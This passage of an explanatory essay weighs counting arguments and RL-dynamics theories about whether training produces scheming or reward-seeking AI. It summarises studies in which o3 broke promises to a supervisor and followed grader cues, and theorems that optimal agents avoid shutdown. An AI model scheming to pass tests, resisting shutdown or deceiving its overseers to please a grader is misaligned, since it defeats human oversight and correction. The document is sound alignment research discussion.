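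The formula implies that learning can change abruptly. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 5, and a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 50. With 1,000 examples, F is about 145 for the simple solution and 445 for the complex one, so the Bayesian learner favours the simple one. Above about 49,000 examples, it favours the complex one. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses similar reasoning to predict that a network learning from rewards will move in stages from simple, poor strategies to complex, good ones. *Patterning* (2026) explains that when two solutions have the same loss, the Bayesian learner favours the one with the lower λ.

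Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls the theory's application to gradient descent a central open question. A commenter under Chan's retraction suggested that the theory already explains why SGD generalizes, because simple functions take up more of the space of weights. One of the theory's defenders disagreed, arguing that it shows that Bayesian learning with very large models need not generalize badly, but that SGD is not Bayesian learning. The defender still thought the Bayesian result could have saved theorists years of confusion.

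A critic in the same discussion objected that the formula assumes large n, whereas overparameterized networks have few examples for their size, so the terms it omits may matter more than λ ln n. The defender replied that such approximations often work well at moderate sizes and that only experiments can show when. The critic expects networks to generalize well even while λ ln n is still the smaller term, and invited supporters of the theory to record the opposite guess.

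## What the record has been used to argue about future AI

Seven of the eight forecasts that were outright wrong were forecasts that some method would fail or prove inadequate. In a 2023 essay, *We May Be Surprised Again*, Ferenc Huszár, a machine learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, recalls that his training in learning theory led him to expect deep learning to fail. He concludes from this mistake that theoretical arguments against language models deserve less trust.

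The record is a reasonable basis for revising doubts that came from missing guarantees, but it doesn't discredit every negative forecast. Theorists were right that gradients would vanish over long delays and that gradient descent would fail to learn large parities. They were also sometimes too optimistic, since classical learning curves greatly underestimated how much data networks would need.

The newer dispute is about what very capable systems would do, and people on both sides of it appeal to the history of overfitting.

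### Carlsmith's counting argument

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith asked whether training might produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well in training to help it gain power later. A schemer's ultimate goal could be almost anything. Even an AI that only wanted to calculate digits of pi would have a reason to please its developers, who might otherwise retrain it or switch it off. An AI that behaves well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as being helpful. This means more kinds of schemer than non-schemer get high reward, so one should expect training to produce a schemer, other things being equal.

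Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and prefers a hazy one. He argues that there seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something about training prevents it. He concedes that this is "not especially principled". He estimates the probability of scheming at roughly 25 percent if developers use ordinary methods to train AIs that have goals and are capable enough to scheme.

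A 2026 forum post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, describes the general form of a counting argument: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. The usual example is the space of goals a superintelligent AI might have, only a tiny part of which is compatible with human survival.

### The same argument applied to addition

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) parody such arguments by applying the same reasoning to overfitting. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while a network that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. There are therefore more ways to overfit than to generalize, so by this reasoning training should produce networks that overfit. Many researchers wrongly expected this of large networks.

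In one example, a network learns to add two numbers of up to four digits from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign an answer to every problem, a number with about 430 million digits. Requiring the right answer on all 992 training problems shortens that number by only about 4,267 digits. If all the remaining assignments were equally likely, the chance of getting at least half of the other problems right would be about 1 in 10^185,000,000. Yet real networks trained on this task do generalize.

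Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no known reason to favour one. The no-free-lunch theorems make the same assumption. The principle works for the faces of a die because people make dice so that each face is equally likely. It would predict that dice often balance on a corner if it were applied to the angle at which they come to rest.

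The AI safety researcher Alex Turner agreed in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), an essay that quotes their argument at length under a heading that puts the evidence from counting arguments at "~0".

Belrose and Pope go further and estimate the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. The parody can't support such a low number, because refuting an argument for scheming removes only one reason to expect it. Near-certainty that scheming won't happen requires separate evidence.

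One argument against expecting scheming is that deep networks behave like collections of shallow ones, which would struggle with the chains of reasoning that scheming needs. But this argument doesn't account for a model's ability to write its reasoning out, and neither did the forecasts about fixed-depth transformers. Another argument is that networks favour functions whose outputs change little as the inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues.

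### Counting functions or counting algorithms

Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the 2019 paper that introduced the modern idea of scheming, replied that counting functions is never sound and that a proper argument counts the algorithms that compute them. Simple functions correspond to many more algorithms, or settings of the weights, than complicated ones do, so this count predicts that networks will generalize.

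In the addition example, suppose someone runs a long string of random bits as a program. The chance of getting any particular k-bit program is 2^−k, so if a program for addition takes 1,000 bits, its probability is 2^−1,000. A program that memorizes the training answers has to contain all 992 of them, at about 14.3 bits each, or 14,173 bits in total. The combined probability of all such programs, whatever they do on other problems, is about 2^−14,173. The addition program is therefore about 2^13,000 times more likely than memorization.

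The argument for scheming may survive this change. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay imagined a program that contains a planner followed by a description of its goal. If the intended goal takes 20 bits to describe, only about one random description in a million specifies it. But if a planner with nearly any goal would behave well in training in order to pursue that goal later, nearly any description produces good behavior in training, and schemers outnumber the intended program by about a million to one.

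The conclusion depends heavily on what else a schemer's program must contain. If the reasoning a schemer needs adds 20 bits to the program, the advantage disappears. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect that extra reasoning would also count against schemers in real training. A schemer has to work out that high scores serve its long-term goal, and stop pursuing them when they don't. A model that simply pursues high scores can skip this reasoning, which may weaken if it goes unused in training.

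Neural networks also differ from random programs. Belrose objected that this way of weighting programs comes from Solomonoff induction, an idealized learner that no computer can implement and that ignores how long a program takes to run. Hubinger answered that the criticism didn't depend on Solomonoff induction and was willing to use a prior from the theory of very wide networks instead, though it would be hard to connect such a prior to a high-level concept like deception. Neither side counted the weight settings that lead to scheming and to honest behaviour, so the claim that more lead to scheming is an empirical guess.

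Some people defend the counting argument by counting the ways to weight the possible goals instead of the goals themselves. They say that almost none of these weightings gives much weight to minds that value human happiness. Wolpert made a similar argument about distributions of problems. Both arguments fail because nobody has justified treating all the weightings, or all the distributions, as equally likely.

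### Where the parallel fails

Carlsmith welcomed the challenge, saying that arguments about scheming had received far too little direct attention and that experiments were the most promising source of evidence. The hazy argument is also harder to parody than the strict one, because someone in 1990 with no results from large networks could reasonably have given overfitting substantial weight. They would have been wrong to keep that opinion after seeing the test errors. On this view, the hazy argument is a starting point for someone who lacks evidence about scheming, and the success of deep learning is evidence mainly about overfitting.

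Another commenter objected that networks generalize today because people spent years finding techniques to prevent overfitting, presumably after early attempts went wrong, and that nobody yet has corresponding techniques to prevent scheming. The history only partly supports this objection. The image networks that Zhang's group trained on CIFAR-10 generalized well even without the standard regularizers, but their architectures, starting weights and step sizes also came from long trial and error, in which engineers discarded the versions that did badly.

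Researchers could discard models that overfit because overfitting shows up on held-out examples. But a scheming model that recognized a test would pass it as part of its plan. Good test scores therefore can't refute the forecast about scheming in the same way they refuted the one about overfitting. This is the main weakness of the parallel between the two forecasts, regardless of how the counting is done.

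A well-known experiment with a video game gives some support to each side. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The network learned to run right and ignored the coin when the researchers moved it, so it had generalized, but to the wrong goal. A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that putting the coin in random places in only a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem. A vast number of strange rules also fit those levels, and the network learned none of them. The fix worked because the researchers could see the mistake and knew which cases would expose it.

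The parody therefore refutes the strict counting argument, which assumes a uniform distribution that training doesn't follow. It leaves the hazy argument weak but unrefuted, and it doesn't show that scheming is unlikely.

### A theorem about most reward functions

A 2021 theorem appears to give one of these worries a more rigorous basis. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues studied agents that choose actions to collect as much reward as possible. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which often means avoiding being switched off.

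Suppose an agent can either accept being switched off or stay on and then choose among 99 other final outcomes. If each of the 100 outcomes has a different reward, and every way of assigning those rewards is equally likely, being switched off has a 1% chance of getting the highest reward, so staying on is optimal 99% of the time. This is true whatever the 100 rewards are.

"Most reward functions" is thus a uniform assumption, though a milder one than in the no-free-lunch theorems. Engineers choose which outcomes to reward, and if they give the highest reward to being switched off, the optimal agent lets itself be switched off. The theorem also describes optimal behaviour for a given reward function, which may differ greatly from what a trained network does. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to agents that needn't be optimal, as long as changing their parameters can redirect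 them towards many different outcomes. "Most" then refers to most settings of those parameters, and which settings training finds remains an open question.

Turner has since warned people against citing the theorem as evidence that real AI systems will seek power, because it describes optimal policies rather than trained ones. A more modest argument doesn't rely on counting. One can take a particular goal, such as earning money over many years, and check directly that being switched off would prevent an AI from achieving it. That argument applies to any AI that pursues such a goal competently, but it doesn't establish that training will produce such an AI.

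### Theories of what training selects

Since then researchers have tried to replace counting with calculations about reinforcement learning, the training process in which a grader scores the model's attempts and each update favours the higher-scoring ones. Turner had pointed out in 2022 that reward needn't become the model's goal, because a model can learn actions that earn high reward without representing reward at all.

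The new theories borrow from evolutionary biology. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task, of which 50 succeed. It uses a confident tone in 40 of the successes and 10 of the failures, so in half of all attempts. If an update doubles the weight of successes relative to failures, the share of confident attempts becomes (2 × 40 + 10)/(2 × 50 + 50), or 60 percent. The grader never rewarded the tone, which spread because it accompanied success. The Price equation gives the same answer in general form:

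change in a trait's average = (covariance of the trait with the weights) / (average weight)

Here the covariance is 0.15 and the average weight is 1.5, so the change is 0.1.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a toy model that chooses from a fixed list of actions. Traits correlated with high-quality actions became more common, and traits correlated with poor ones became rarer, although the reward function didn't include any of them. A trait couldn't spread if none of the available actions displayed it.

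For a single update of this kind, the Price equation is an identity, like the split of error into bias and variance, so it can't be wrong. It becomes a forecast only if somebody measures the covariance early and assumes it will persist. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of a similar forecast. The developers of the Beam language model fitted one learning constant to a single training run, then used it to predict, from the model before reinforcement learning, how far various parts of the reward would rise. Across 318 runs, predictions were better when they combined a behaviour's starting frequency with its advantage under the reward function than when they used starting frequency alone.

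This prediction is more like the successful ones about starting weights and learning rates than like the counting arguments, because developers can measure both quantities before a run and they chose the reward function themselves. But it covers behaviours they already know how to detect.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what its grader will reward and acts on that, is one trait that could spread in this way. It differs from reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives an example of reward-seeking without reward hacking, in which a model could cheat on a programming test but does the work properly because it reasons that the grader would probably notice. A reward-seeker isn't necessarily a schemer either, because it may want a good score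 for its own sake.

*Physics of RL* presents a toy model of when training should favor reward-seeking. On each attempt in an environment (a type of training task), the system either reasons about reward or uses a local skill suited to that environment. Each approach starts at some skill level and improves with practice at some rate, and practice in one environment may transfer to others.

Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts. With one environment, the skill specific to that environment can get practice from up to 10,000 attempts. With 1,000 environments, each such skill gets practice from at most ten, while skill at working out what a grader rewards can still benefit from all 10,000 if it transfers perfectly. More varied training should therefore favour reward-seeking. The model also implies that more variety can make up for reward-seeking being rarer at the start, and that the initial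 rate of reward-seeking and the number of environments needed to offset it lie roughly on a straight line on logarithmic scales.

The prediction assumes that reward-seeking gives some advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills. The post calls several other assumptions unrealistic, including that improving a local skill doesn't help a reward-seeker at all. A commenter added that arithmetic is also useful in many environments, so general usefulness doesn't single out reward-seeking. Varied training could favour ordinary competence instead.

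Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published by Teun van der Weij and colleagues in December 2026, presents a more general framework called trait selection decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It also predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. The group tested the decomposition itself on several kinds of training, but even if it correctly describes how traits spread, reward-seeking may not be the trait that spreads.

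### Measuring reward-seeking

A reward-seeker and a model that follows its developers' intentions behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. They trained the models on these preferences instead of stating them in the prompt because a capable model may recognize a prompted preference as a test.

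Researchers compared an early and a late copy of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run without safety training. Both copies promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that the task required.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

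On 14 coding evaluations, models from the late stages also followed the grader's preferences more on harmless matters of style, such as the choice of quotation mark. The gaps in how much they followed other authorities, such as users and a fictional EU regulation, changed comparatively little, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to whatever the documents described.

To check the method on models with known leanings, the group trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* reports that, on short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. The original model had a gap of 33 points in the grader's favour, while a version that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack had a gap of 86.

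In one selected transcript, a late version of o3 was asked for a random odd number, but answered 4 after stray data next to the request showed that a grader rewarded even numbers. This counts somewhat against Belrose and Pope's suggestion that networks do not readily change their behaviour in response to subtle cues.

These results fit the theory that reinforcement learning can select for reward-seeking, but they come from one training run, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce the effect, or the o3 run may have been unusual. Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, nevertheless writes that models are now "pretty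 convergently" reward-seeking. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Olmo result unless it applies only to the most heavily trained models.

Neither study tests the prediction about variety, because neither varied the number of environments while holding computation fixed. A direct test would train copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of task, with the same total computation for each copy. Researchers would then measure the gap in the grader's favour on tasks that none of the copies had seen. A gap that grew steadily with variety would support the theory, especially if a model that started with less reward-seeking needed more environments, in the proportion that the toy model implies. A flat or shrinking gap would refute the prediction if reward-seeking was present at the start, gave an advantage and transferred well. Researchers would have to measure those conditions in advance,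 because otherwise they could blame a failed prediction on the trait being too rare or transferring badly.

### Danger, limits and safety

Most arguments that advanced AI will be dangerous assume that it will be very capable, and the record of failed forecasts that AI wouldn't work gives that assumption some support. Those forecasts are much weaker evidence about whether capable systems will have bad goals, because few of them were about goals. The record is evidence against arguments for danger that depend on a uniform count, as the strict counting argument does. An argument from measured training pressures doesn't have that defect, though its own simplifying assumptions may be wrong, as the tangent kernel's were.

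Claims about what AI systems can't do resemble the failed forecasts most closely, and offering them as reassurance doesn't make them more reliable. A theorem about shallow networks is as poor a reason to rule out scheming by language models as it was to rule out reasoning.

Claims that an AI is safe have the least history behind them. The nearest parallel is the flawed convergence proof for Adam, which did little harm because engineers could see whether the loss was falling. Developers might get no such warning if an assurance about an AI's motives were wrong. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning to behave beneficially in realistic situations, and found improvements in more than 80 percent of their measurements across more than 50 benchmarks. This is good evidence against the claim that training never produces the behaviour developers aim for.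 But, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a competent reward-seeking model would also do well on alignment tests, so benchmark scores can't show why a model behaves well. Measuring how its behaviour changes when it expects a different grader, or none, would be more informative.
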